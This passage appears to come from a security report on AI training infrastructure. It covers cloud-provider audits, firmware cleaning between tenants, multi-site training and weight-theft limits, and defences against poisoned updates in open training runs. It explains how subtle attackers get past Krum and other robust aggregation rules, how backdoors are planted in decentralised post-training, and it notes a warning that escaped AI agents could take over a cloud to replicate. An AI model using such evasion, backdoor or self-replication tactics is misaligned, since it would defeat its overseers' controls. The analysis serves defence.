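A developer can't assume that even a large cloud provider keeps everything up to date. Microsoft's Azure had an Nvidia driver below the minimum safe version in both environments where the auditors checked it. Azure passed the container software checks, which they ran in one of those environments. An unnamed smaller provider failed four checks that Azure passed. An outdated driver does not by itself let one tenant reach another. Azure later fell from Gold to Silver in the ratings, but these reflect speed, reliability and price as well as security. Only a handful of the neoclouds tracked security bulletins automatically, and most of the others installed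 fixes once a month or less often.

Attackers have started to show more interest in these companies. *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) lists recent breaches at Lightning AI and at Fireworks, which runs models for other companies. The Fireworks breach affected Cursor, Notion and Uber. These cases make the audit's findings harder to dismiss as purely theoretical, but they don't confirm them, because a provider can be breached without one tenant attacking another. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the audit by warning that AI agents that escape control could take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves.

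### A DPU that trusts the customer

The firewall rules on a DPU protect other tenants only if the tenant on that server can't control the DPU. Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* states that its BlueField DPUs ship by default in a mode that trusts the server's administrator, who can update the DPU's firmware and change how it operates. This default suits a company whose own staff run both the server and the network, but on a rented bare-metal server the administrator is the customer, who could therefore control the DPU in this mode.

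If the provider keeps the default setting, the server has a private link to the DPU's own processor. A tenant could use it to install a different operating system on the DPU, then remove the firewall rules for that server or try to join another tenant's virtual network. The damage would depend on whether the switches and the other servers' DPUs make their own checks.

Nvidia also offers a "zero-trust" mode, which can close the private link and stop the server from installing firmware on the DPU. The server's administrator can't turn this mode off without access to the DPU itself or its management controller. Nvidia's own software for running rented machines lists "The machine is untrustworthy" as its first operating principle and already treats tenants as untrusted.

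Nanos and colleagues found the open link on at least one server, but they checked only a handful of providers, too few to estimate how common the mistake is. Changing the mode is easy on a new machine, but it requires a restart, so on a cluster in use the provider has to agree with the tenant on a pause. The setting is specific to BlueField, so a developer whose other providers use AMD's or Amazon's cards has to find out separately what those cards let the server's administrator do.

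### Cleaning a machine between tenants

When a tenant leaves, the provider normally wipes the server's drives and installs a new operating system. This leaves the UEFI, BMC and DPU firmware unchanged because it is stored separately, so a DPU altered by one tenant would keep running that tenant's code when the next tenant uses the server.

Eclypsium's *The Missing Security Primer for Bare Metal Cloud Services* (2019) points out that a bare-metal server may have had dozens of "owners", each with direct control of the hardware. In an experiment it named Cloudborne, Eclypsium rented a server from IBM's SoftLayer cloud, made a harmless change to the firmware of its baseboard management controller (BMC) and added a BMC user account. It then returned the server and later rented it again. IBM's cleaning process had removed the extra account but not the altered firmware. Dark Reading's *'Cloudborne'*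 reports that the BMC's logs and administrator password had also survived, so a new customer could see what an earlier one had done, and an earlier one could log in again.

TechBeacon's *Public cloud bare-metal* reports that IBM rated the problem "low", while Eclypsium gave it 9.3 out of 10. Eclypsium sells firmware security, but its rating seems more accurate for a customer with valuable data, because an attacker only needs to rent the machine before that customer does. IBM responded by reinstalling BMC firmware, erasing the logs and changing the passwords between customers.

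Small risks add up when many people have used the same hardware. Suppose each node has had 24 tenants over two years, and one tenancy in 1,000 leaves altered firmware that the cleaning misses. The chance that a given node carries it is

1 − 0.999²⁴ = 0.024

or 2.4%. A developer that rents 250 of these nodes should expect about six altered ones. Nobody has measured the true rate, which may be far lower, but a cluster of new machines avoids this particular risk altogether.

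Thoroughly cleaning a machine between tenants involves more than erasing its drives. Nvidia's *Tenant Lifecycle Cleanup* includes securely erasing the drives, overwriting the memory, removing the old tenant's InfiniBand settings and resetting the platform before the machine returns to the pool. Nanos and colleagues also recommend reinstalling the DPU's operating system and firmware. The provider should then check the result through attestation where the device supports it.

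Staff can bypass even a good cleaning procedure. If a machine gets stuck, they may delete its record and start again. Nvidia's *Force deleting and rebuilding NICo hosts* warns that this skips the cleaning and could leave the last tenant's operating system running. A provider under pressure to deliver scarce GPUs has a reason to take such shortcuts, so it needs a rule that no machine reaches a new tenant without a completed cleaning record.

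Long rentals avoid frequent changes of tenant but can delay firmware updates. The same Nvidia software schedules UEFI and BMC updates for when a machine has no tenant, according to the company. If a developer keeps a cluster for three years, those updates may have to wait until the contract ends. Firmware fixes already take months to reach providers, so the contract should set times when the developer hands over groups of nodes for updates.

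### Why leading developers rent whole machines

Large developers would probably rent whole clusters even without the security benefit. They want thousands of connected accelerators in one place, reserved for years, as Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes. Renting whole machines also removes several of the weaknesses in the audit. No other tenant's container or virtual machine runs on the same server. The developer installs its own operating system and Kubernetes, so it can fix a container flaw on the day an update appears, without waiting for the provider.

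At the provider with one login key for all nodes, a thief or a dishonest employee could have changed anything on them. Read-only access would have let that person view the systems but not replace a checkpoint or start a program. Viewing can still do harm, because logs and job settings show a model's size and training progress and sometimes contain passwords. A developer should therefore limit the provider to the measurements it needs to find broken hardware.

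These arrangements don't cover anything beneath the operating system. The provider usually still controls the BMCs, the switches and the InfiniBand manager, and its technicians can open the servers. An administrator could use a BMC to restart a node from another drive. Disk encryption would protect the stored checkpoints if the keys were kept elsewhere, but the restart would still interrupt the node's work.

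In zero-trust mode, the developer can neither tamper with the DPU nor inspect it. This leaves the provider with a separate computer inside every node that may be able to read the server's memory, as in Eclypsium's demonstration. If other tenants share the network, zero-trust mode still seems the better choice, because without it each tenant depends on the good behaviour of all the others. A developer that is the only tenant of a site could instead ask to run the DPUs itself, or to have cards without an active processor.

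A developer can check some of this before moving any weights to the cluster. It can test from its own nodes whether machines outside its partition are visible and whether the link to the DPU is open. It can also ask for each server's cleaning record. These tests take little time compared with a training run, but the developer has to repeat them whenever the provider replaces a node or changes the network.

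## Can one training run safely span several sites?

A developer can protect the traffic between sites fairly well, but each site usually holds a complete copy of the model, so a thief needs access only to the least protected site. Several companies and government laboratories still train across sites, though the SL5 draft may rule this out for the most capable models. Spreading a run across sites can keep it going when one fails, depending on the training method, but a backup elsewhere gives some of the same protection.

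### What the sites send each other

In synchronous training, the sites combine their gradients at every step. Each site can first average the gradients of its own workers, so it sends only one number per weight. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, each site then sends 2 terabytes and receives 2 terabytes per step. If a step takes ten seconds, each site needs 200 gigabytes a second in each direction, which would fill sixteen 100-gigabit links.

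Low-communication training sends far less data between sites. In DiLoCo, a method from Google, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then calculates how far each weight has moved since the last exchange. The sites average these movements and apply the result to the shared model. Suppose two sites start with a weight of 0.8000, and after 100 steps one has 0.7900 and the other 0.7940. The weight has fallen by 0.0100 and 0.0060, or 0.0080 on average, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 0.7920. Google got better models by also carrying over part of the earlier movements. Exchanging once every 100 steps, instead of after every step, cuts average traffic to a hundredth.

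*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one fragment per step, so the link never has to carry the whole model at once. Each group of machines sends its fragments to a central program, the syncer, which updates the shared model and sends fragments back without waiting for groups that are slow or offline.

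In this design, the fragments are pieces of the weights themselves, so anyone who can decrypt one site's traffic for 24 steps (four minutes, at ten seconds a step) gets a nearly current copy of the whole model. The syncer also holds all the weights, but it runs on ordinary CPU servers, which a security team might guard less closely than accelerators. The syncer gives more influence to groups that report processing more data, so a compromised site could gain influence by overstating how much it processed.

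A developer can also put the first half of the model's layers at one site and the rest at another. *CrossPipe* (2025) describes a system designed to schedule this kind of training efficiently across data centres. The sites exchange intermediate results for each piece of text, and neither holds the whole model during a step. This doesn't necessarily save much traffic. Based on Scher and Thiergart's figures for Llama 3, the intermediate results for one step come to about 520 gigabytes in each direction, compared with about 810 for gradients. The run also stops if either site is lost.

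### Multi-site training in 2025 and 2026

Companies split training runs across sites mainly because one site can't supply enough power. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), large training jobs are quickly outgrowing the power and space of a single facility. In a talk quoted in *SDR-RDMA* (2025), OpenAI said it "had to go to multi-cluster training" for GPT-4.5, although several clusters can share one site. Lockwood's *multicluster training*, a collection of operators' statements, notes that Google trained synchronously across data centres, with a full copy of the model in each large group of TPUs.

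Meta has disclosed the most about the links between its sites. Its Prometheus cluster will use a gigawatt of power and connect tens of thousands of GPUs in several buildings within one region. The same type of network also joins regions, at 16 to 48 petabits a second for each pair, according to Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026). At the lower speed, the network would carry 2 terabytes between two regions in a millisecond. Meta protects this traffic with MACsec, a standard that encrypts data between neighbouring network devices. Each device normally decrypts the data before passing it on, so MACsec protects against someone who taps the fibre but not against someone who controls a switch.

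Microsoft has linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the traffic runs over dedicated fibre-optic cables, so it doesn't compete with other customers' data. Microsoft's technical post doesn't mention encryption on these links, but they may still be encrypted.

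RDMA transfers between fabric cards have no built-in encryption or authentication (*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers*, 2026). A developer that extends its fabric to another site therefore has to protect the traffic using network cards, switches or separate encryption devices. Otherwise, someone on the route could read or alter gradients.

Low-communication training works over much slower links. Google DeepMind (2026) trained a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. At two bytes per weight, that model is 24 gigabytes, so a thief could copy it in 96 seconds even at 2 gigabits a second.

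*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues, 2026) describes training one language model on three supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 kilometres apart. One has Nvidia accelerators and the other two have AMD accelerators. The sites share no file system and schedule their jobs separately, so the software is designed to handle the absence of any of them. It assigns each batch of training data to one site at a time and takes it back if that site stops responding.

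US nuclear-weapons laboratories have a different reason to train across sites: some of their data can't leave the laboratory that owns it. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that connects Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos. Each site opens an encrypted SSH connection to a central server, and only model weights cross it. The laboratories first tested the system on public scientific papers, then deployed it on classified machines, including the supercomputer El Capitan. This suggests that organisations with very strict security will send weights between sites, at least when they control every site. Kotevska and colleagues warn that an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates, even though the data itself never leaves its site, so the laboratories also review what they release.

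### What each extra site adds

Linking every site directly to every other takes *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 links for *n* sites, or one link for two sites, six for four and 28 for eight. Each link needs encryption keys at both ends, and somebody has to create, store and replace them. Connecting every site only to a central syncer takes fewer links, but makes the syncer's site a more attractive target for attackers.

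Each site that holds the full model is also another place to steal it from. Suppose four sites each have a 1% chance per year of losing the weights, and the risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.99⁴ = 0.039

or 3.9%. If one of the four is badly run and has a 10% risk, the total rises to 12.7%, and better protection at the other three can't bring it below 10%.

Physical security is expensive to repeat at every site. Thiergart and colleagues base their building rules on those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secrets. Areas with access to protected information must have no windows where safety codes allow, shielding against stray radio signals, and double-door entrances that admit only authorised people. At least two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Guards must answer alarms within 5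 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. Every site on the network has to meet the rules that apply to it, so a developer needs enough vetted staff and nearby guards for each one. If another company runs a building, it has to agree to all of this. Confidential computing offers only limited protection there, because the company's staff can open the servers.

The law also varies between sites, even within the United States. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether developers can monitor staff closely enough under privacy laws in California and Illinois. They also don't know what would count as equivalent vetting for foreign citizens and offices abroad. A foreign government might order a local company to hand over equipment or keys. Encryption offers limited protection against such an order, because a site training the model must be able to decrypt the weights.

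### Would a limit on outgoing data prevent theft?

A developer can restrict how much data leaves a site, so that a thief who gets in can't send the weights out in a useful time. Without a restriction, a copy of the trillion-weight model leaves quickly over a 100-gigabit link:

2 terabytes × 8 bits per byte / 100 gigabits per second = 160 seconds

If hardware at the boundary let out only 1 gigabyte a day, the same theft would take 2,000 days, or about five and a half years. By then the model would probably have lost most of its value.

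Limiting data transfer suits a site that only runs finished models, because text is tiny compared with weights. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 GPUs running Llama 3 would receive at most about 85 kilobytes of text a second and send out less. In synchronous training, the same GPUs would have to send 131 gigabytes of gradients a second, about 1.5 million times as much. Since there is one gradient for every weight, if a limit of 1 gigabyte a day makes copying the weights take 2,000 days, one full exchange of gradients between sites would take just as long.

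Developers can train under a tighter bandwidth limit if they compress updates and exchange them less often. Scher and Thiergart think developers could probably exchange updates a hundredth as often and also compress them a hundredfold. They base this on separate experiments. In one, researchers compressed gradients 117-fold while fine-tuning an existing model. In another, a small model with 150 million weights trained about as well as usual while exchanging updates only every 500 steps. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that multiplying the two savings gives only a rough estimate.

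Thieves can also use compression. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that a thief could compress a stolen model to about one bit per weight, then retrain it to repair some of the damage. This would shrink the trillion-weight model from 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes. The table shows the lowest limit that would still allow each kind of training, assuming ten-second steps, and how quickly a thief could steal the model by using the entire limit.

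| Exchange between sites | Outgoing data each site needs | Time to steal 2 terabytes | Time to steal 125 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 200 gigabytes a second | 10 seconds | Under 1 second |
| Every 100 steps | 2 gigabytes a second | 17 minutes | 1 minute |
| Every 100 steps, compressed 100-fold | 20 megabytes a second | 28 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Once a day, compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 6 days |

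If sites exchange updates less often, the data limit can be lower, which slows a thief by the same factor. But exchanging once a day means 8,640 steps between exchanges, far more than in the experiments, and this might make the model worse. Compressing the updates also allows a lower limit, but a thief can compress the stolen weights to get them out sooner. With a limit of 1 gigabyte a day, stealing the compressed model would take 125 days, but a compressed exchange of 20 gigabytes would take 20 days, so a 54-day training run would have time for only two exchanges.

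A limit on traffic volume also can't distinguish gradients from stolen weights, because it only counts bytes. In Google's newer method, even the legitimate traffic consists of weights. Encrypted gradients and weights both look like random data, so a device that inspected the contents would have to decrypt them first, which would make it another target.

If training uses nearly the whole allowance, a thief who takes a large share of it will slow the run and may attract attention. But a thief could take much less and still succeed. Under the third arrangement in the table, using 1% of the allowance would be enough to steal the compressed model in about a week. Restricting where the data can go helps more. If a link leads only to another of the developer's sites, the thief also needs a way to get the data out of that site. But a thief with access to the second site can steal the copy that is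 already there.

### The SL5 draft's rules for weights and links

Thiergart and colleagues would restrict the movement of weights much more than that of other data. Their SL5 network can span several sites but has no connection to outside networks. It contains weight enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines with direct access to the weights of the most capable models. Developers may train, run and study these models only inside an enclave, using code that they have tested and signed.

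Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. A developer can have enclaves at several facilities, but may not connect them directly by network. Hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long even if nobody noticed. The draft doesn't set a specific limit, because the right one depends on the model's size and the expected attacker. To stay under the limit, a developer could keep a model's reasoning text inside the enclave and send out only its final answers. The approach depends on the weights being much larger than anything that has to leave the enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues want other protections where they aren't.

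Data that doesn't contain the weights may travel between sites over encrypted links. Each link has at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series, following a US National Security Agency practice called the "Rule of Two". The second device encrypts the output of the first, so a flaw or backdoor in one product doesn't expose the data. The second device also makes an outage more likely, because the link can go down if either device fails. The draft doesn't settle how to provide backups for devices that stop all traffic when they fail.

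Transfers above an enclave's limit have to go on encrypted physical media. The drives can hold enough data, but delivery is too slow for a synchronous run, which would have to wait for a courier at every step.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across sites "may prove infeasible" under these rules. They offer what they call a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Sites could work separately and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. This seems more plausible for reinforcement learning than for other training because much of the computing goes into the attempts, which each site can make alone. But nobody appears to have shown that it works for a leading model.

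Whether to keep the ban on network connections between enclaves is unresolved. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether several encryption devices in series can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. An attacker would probably look for a flaw in the devices, steal a key or recruit someone who manages the devices, rather than try to break the encryption mathematically. Government agencies and their contractors can buy encryption devices certified to a higher standard than those normally available to private developers. The nuclear laboratories' experience is therefore only partial evidence that a company could secure such links.

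Microsoft already expects the largest training runs to need more than one site, which makes the single-facility rule harder to accept. If that remains the case, a developer that adopts SL5 in 2028 or 2029 may have to train a smaller model than a competitor that doesn't.

### Is a run at several sites harder to stop?

Whether more sites keep a run going depends on the training method. Suppose each of four sites is out of action 1% of the time, independently of the others. At least one is down 3.9% of the time, but all four are down together only

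0.01⁴ = 0.00000001

or one hundred-millionth of the time. A synchronous run that needs every site would therefore stop about four times as often as a run at one site. A low-communication run can carry on with whichever sites remain.

Douillard and colleagues simulated a fleet of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. With the chips divided into eight independent groups, the fleet spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for a synchronous run that could drop failed machines and continue. The resulting models performed about equally well on tests. However, the largest model had only 9 billion weights, and the team used thousands of real chips, far fewer than it simulated. All the groups also depend on the syncer, so a developer would want a spare at another site.

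Power failures are one reason to spread a training run across several sites. Microsoft left out on-site generators and battery backup for the GPUs at its Atlanta site because the local grid is reliable and the savings are large. Microsoft says the site can achieve 99.99% availability, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. That figure describes ordinary faults, so it is weak evidence of how the site would withstand a deliberate attack on its power supply.

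In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that damage to several of Amazon's zones (groups of data centres meant to fail independently) effectively took the whole Bahrain region offline. In September, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Customers in both countries permanently lost data, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026). In July, Iranian state-linked media reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main Bahrain hub with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

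These losses are a strong argument for keeping copies in another region, since one war damaged several supposedly independent zones in Bahrain, but a weaker argument for training in several regions. A 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about 19 minutes to send at 100 gigabits a second. If the developer encrypts it and keeps the key elsewhere, the weights need never be readable at the backup site. After an attack, the developer could restart from that copy if it had spare accelerators somewhere. Training at several sites has the further advantage that the surviving accelerators are already training the model.

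Local law can prevent customers from keeping even a safe backup. iMagazine's *Irańskie drony i absurdalne prawo* (2026) attributes part of the Amazon data loss to "absurd" legal rules. A law that requires data to stay in a country, for example, can make it illegal to store a copy far enough away to survive an attack on the original.

The strikes have also made AI campuses abroad harder to justify. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that by September Amazon was telling customers to leave the affected data centres and had given no date for recovery, while the Emirates was considering building underground. The Emirates had spent years persuading US officials to sell it advanced AI chips, and in May 2025 it announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Officials said OpenAI would be the first tenant and eventually take a fifth of it. Hindustan Times'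 *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), citing people familiar with the matter, reports that OpenAI had still not signed a lease. OpenAI didn't comment, so it isn't clear how much the strikes contributed to the delay.

A developer can protect a run against the loss of one site without building abroad. Two sites as far apart as Wisconsin and Atlanta are unlikely to suffer the same storm or local power failure, and both are under the same federal government. A war or a failure in shared software could still affect both.

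## What changes when the machines belong to strangers?

Some projects train a model over the internet on machines that belong to many people. The organiser can't inspect the hardware, lock the server hall or vet the staff, so security depends on controlling who joins and checking what they send back. These checks can catch crude sabotage and participants who skip their work, but they are much weaker against backdoors and small, persistent changes.

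### The largest open runs

Early projects admitted only approved participants. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 nodes at a time. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the later training of Consilience, a model with 40 billion weights, as the largest distributed run at the time. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Consilience checkpoint scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four possible answers to each question. Lidin and colleagues were comparing it with their own model, but the checkpoint is public, so others can repeat the test.

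*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a training run that anyone could join. Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning, which suits slow connections, to improve a model with 32 billion parameters.

Covenant-72B, from the project then called Templar, set a record in March 2026 with 72 billion weights and about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. The run had 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200s, for a total of about 160 accelerators. The largest company fleets have hundreds of thousands. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was a bit old-fashioned for 2026. By April the same network was planning a run with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

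| Run | Year | Weights | Who took part | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | Approved participants, up to 14 nodes at once | Approval |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | Approved participants | Approval |
| INTELLECT-2 | 2025 | 32 billion | Anyone | Checks on random samples of work |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | Anyone with eight B200s; at least 70 over the run | A score for each update, and a limit on its size |
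| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | Anyone who met the entry rules; 330 nodes over the run | Entry checks and signed credentials |

Each Covenant-72B participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then uploaded a compressed update showing how its weights had changed. A program called Gauntlet applied some of these updates to the model and measured whether the model's error fell on a small batch of text. Gauntlet also assigned each participant a share of the training data. If an update helped more on random text than on the participant's own share, the participant got a negative score, because they had probably copied someone else's work. The software then scaled the updates relative to their median size so that none could dominate. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates each round and Gauntlet accepted 16.9.

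Gauntlet would probably miss a well-made backdoor. An update that improves the model on ordinary text gets a good score, and ordinary text doesn't contain the backdoor's trigger.

The company Pluralis relied more on entry checks. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs. A node needed enough memory, a fast connection, a login and an unmodified copy of the software. Pluralis then gave it a signed credential that other nodes could check for themselves. The credential soon expired, so Pluralis could expel a node by refusing to renew it. Computers at 612 internet addresses asked to join, but only 208 got in, mainly because the run was usually full.

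The software check is weak without attestation because a machine's owner can change the program after it passes. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the organiser has no privileged way to confirm that an admitted node is doing its work. Pluralis limited the possible damage by keeping the averaging and the first and last parts of the model on its own machines.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

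A Byzantine worker is a participant that may send any false result. One such worker can move a plain average as far as it likes. In *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same is true of every linear rule, which multiplies each worker's gradient by a fixed number and adds up the results:

result = *a*₁*g*₁ + *a*₂*g*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*g*ₙ

If the last worker wants the result to be *U*, it sends

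(*U* − *a*₁*g*₁ − … − *a*ₙ₋₁*g*ₙ₋₁) / *a*ₙ

Everything except *U* then cancels out. Reducing a suspicious worker's *a* doesn't help unless it is reduced to zero, because the worker can send a larger number to compensate. The averaging that Avraham and colleagues describe is a rule of this kind, applied to weights instead of gradients. It gives more influence to nodes that have processed more data and has no test for outliers, so Pluralis depended on keeping attackers out.

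Researchers have proposed several rules that are not linear. The median takes the middle value for each weight. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in the same paper, selects one worker's entire gradient. To tolerate *f* Byzantine workers among *n*, it gives each gradient a score:

score = sum of squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours

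Krum selects the gradient with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires *n* > 2*f* + 2, where *n* is the number of workers and *f* is the number of attackers, so tolerating one attacker requires at least five workers.

Suppose four honest workers find gradients of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.45 for one weight, an average of 0.25. A fifth worker, an attacker, sends −4. The plain average becomes −0.6, which would move the weight in the wrong direction. The median is 0.20, and the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values, is (0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.183. Krum scores each gradient by adding the squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, then selects the gradient with the lowest score. Here it selects 0.20, which scores 0.05² + 0.10² = 0.0125, while the attacker's gradient scores 4.1² + 4.2² = 34.45.

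If the attacker sends 0.11 instead, that number's score is 0.01² + 0.09² = 0.0082. The next lowest score is 0.0101, so Krum selects the attacker's number.

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −4 | Result if the attacker sends 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.600 | 0.222 |
| Median | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.183 | 0.187 |
| Krum | 0.200 | 0.110 |

The three robust rules prevent the disaster, but against the subtle attack the plain average comes closest to the honest value of 0.25. The median performs best overall in this example, staying between 0.20 and 0.25 whatever the attacker sends.

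Krum has another weakness in large models because it compares whole gradients. Suppose two honest gradients differ by about *s* for each of a billion weights, so their squared distance is about a billion × *s*². An attacker who copies an honest gradient and changes one weight by 3,000*s* adds only about 9 million × *s*² to the squared distance, which is less than 1%. El Mhamdi and colleagues described this problem in 2018 and proposed Bulyan, a rule that uses Krum to choose a group of gradients and then discards extreme values for each weight separately.

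### Attacks that look like honest work

Attackers can do more if several send the same slightly wrong value. In *A Little Is Enough* (2019), Baruch and colleagues had corrupt workers estimate the normal spread of gradients from their own data and send values just inside it. Corrupting a fifth of the workers was enough to badly damage an image classifier or give it a backdoor, despite the defences available at the time.

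In *SENTINEL*, Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) tested similar attacks on a language model whose layers they had divided among 128 workers. Each worker passed its intermediate results forward to the next group of layers and gradients back to the previous one. A quarter of the workers in each group were attackers. SENTINEL, a defence from Pluralis, places trusted verifiers between the groups. Each verifier keeps a running average of the numbers that normally pass through it and flags workers whose numbers stray too far from that average.

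| Attack | Attackers caught | Final loss with SENTINEL | Final loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.819 | 3.821 |
| Random numbers as intermediate results | 100% | 3.827 | 7.778 |
| Noise within the normal range, in intermediate results | 100% | 3.826 | 7.682 |
| Noise within the normal range, in gradients | 79% | 3.943 | 4.176 |
| Flipping the sign of 10% of gradient entries | 0% | 3.982 | 3.994 |

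Dolatabadi and colleagues conclude that the attacks their method misses do little harm. That is fair for sabotage, since the missed attacks raised the final loss by less than 5%, but loss on ordinary text is weak evidence about backdoors. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) controlled only one middle group of layers during the later stages of training and still gave the model a backdoor. The backdoor continued to work in 60% of cases after they gave the model further safety training.

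SENTINEL also requires the verifiers and the workers with the first and last layers to be honest. All workers must be honest for the first 1,000 steps, and more than half of each group must be honest after that. On a larger model, with 4 billion weights, it caught 69% of the attackers.

The assumption of an honest majority is especially doubtful in an open run, because one person can register many machines. Covenant-72B averaged about 17 updates per round, so nine participants made a majority. The 72 B200s needed for nine participants would cost $8,640 a day at an assumed price of $5 per accelerator-hour, which many criminal groups and any state could afford. The attacker's updates would still have to score well enough for Gauntlet to accept them.

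Subtle attacks are harder to spot when the workers' data differs. In the five-worker example, the worker that found 0.45 may be honest but have different data, such as medical records when the others have news articles. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all leave out its value when the attacker sends −4. If the organiser widens the accepted range to include such workers, attackers can use the wider range too. An organiser that hands out the data, as in Covenant-72B, can keep the workers' shares similar.

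Organisations that train together because they can't share their data don't have this option. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied groups of this kind, in which each member trains an adapter (a small set of extra weights) and exchanges it with its neighbours. One poisoned member made its neighbours' models refuse prompts containing a secret trigger 48% to 63% of the time. With their defence, CHORUS, each member tests incoming adapters before using them, which reduced the rate to 2.2% or less. Members don't need to share test data or know the trigger.

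### Recomputing a sample

An organiser can also check the work directly by repeating part of it on a trusted machine. If it repeats a random share *q* of the pieces of work and a participant falsifies *k* of them, the chance of catching the participant is

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

If each piece has a *q* = 5% chance of being checked, someone who fakes 50 pieces is caught 92% of the time, but someone who fakes one is caught only 5% of the time. Sampling therefore works well against people who habitually skip work to save money, and requiring a deposit strengthens it. If a participant saves $1 by faking a piece and loses the deposit when caught, cheating is unprofitable once the deposit exceeds $19, though this won't deter a saboteur who is willing to lose the money.

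Repeating the work on a different chip can give a different answer even when everyone is honest. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00 + 0.004, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, then loses the second 0.004 in the same way. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008 and rounds that to 1.01.

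Chips with different designs divide up long sums differently. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that Nvidia leaves many details of rounding and ordering in its matrix circuits unspecified. In tests of finished models, *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical outputs every time on the same type of GPU, even in different servers, but never between an A100 and an H100, both made by Nvidia.

A checker can accept small differences, as Prime Intellect's TOPLOC does, or force every chip to add in the same order, as Gensyn's Verde does.

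### TOPLOC's fingerprints

TOPLOC checks that a participant really ran a particular model on a particular prompt. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, explain the procedure:

1. While the model generates text, the participant's software looks at the numbers that come out of its last layer once every 32 tokens.
2. It picks the 128 largest, because rounding affects large numbers less than small ones.
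3. It stores their positions and values as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. The full set of numbers for 32 tokens would take about 262,000.
4. The checker feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model. This is much faster than generating the text, because the checker can process all the tokens at once.
5. It compares its own 128 numbers with the stored ones. It rejects the work if more than 38 have a different exponent, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

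Honest runs on different GPUs and with different software had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs with an instruction secretly added to the prompt had at least 67, and runs with a different model had at least 125. The limit of 38 therefore separated honest from dishonest work without error in these tests, which covered several models and two types of GPU.

Smaller changes to the model are harder to catch. Ong and colleagues say that TOPLOC might not reliably detect that a participant is running the model with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers, or has trained it slightly further. A participant can also generate the text with a model that needs less compute and use the correct model only to produce the fingerprints. TOPLOC suits reinforcement learning, where participants generate a lot of text, but it doesn't check gradients.

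### Verde's referee

At least two participants can run the same training job, with a referee that has little computing power settling any disagreement. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) shows that the referee always accepts the right answer if at least one participant is honest, even if most are not.

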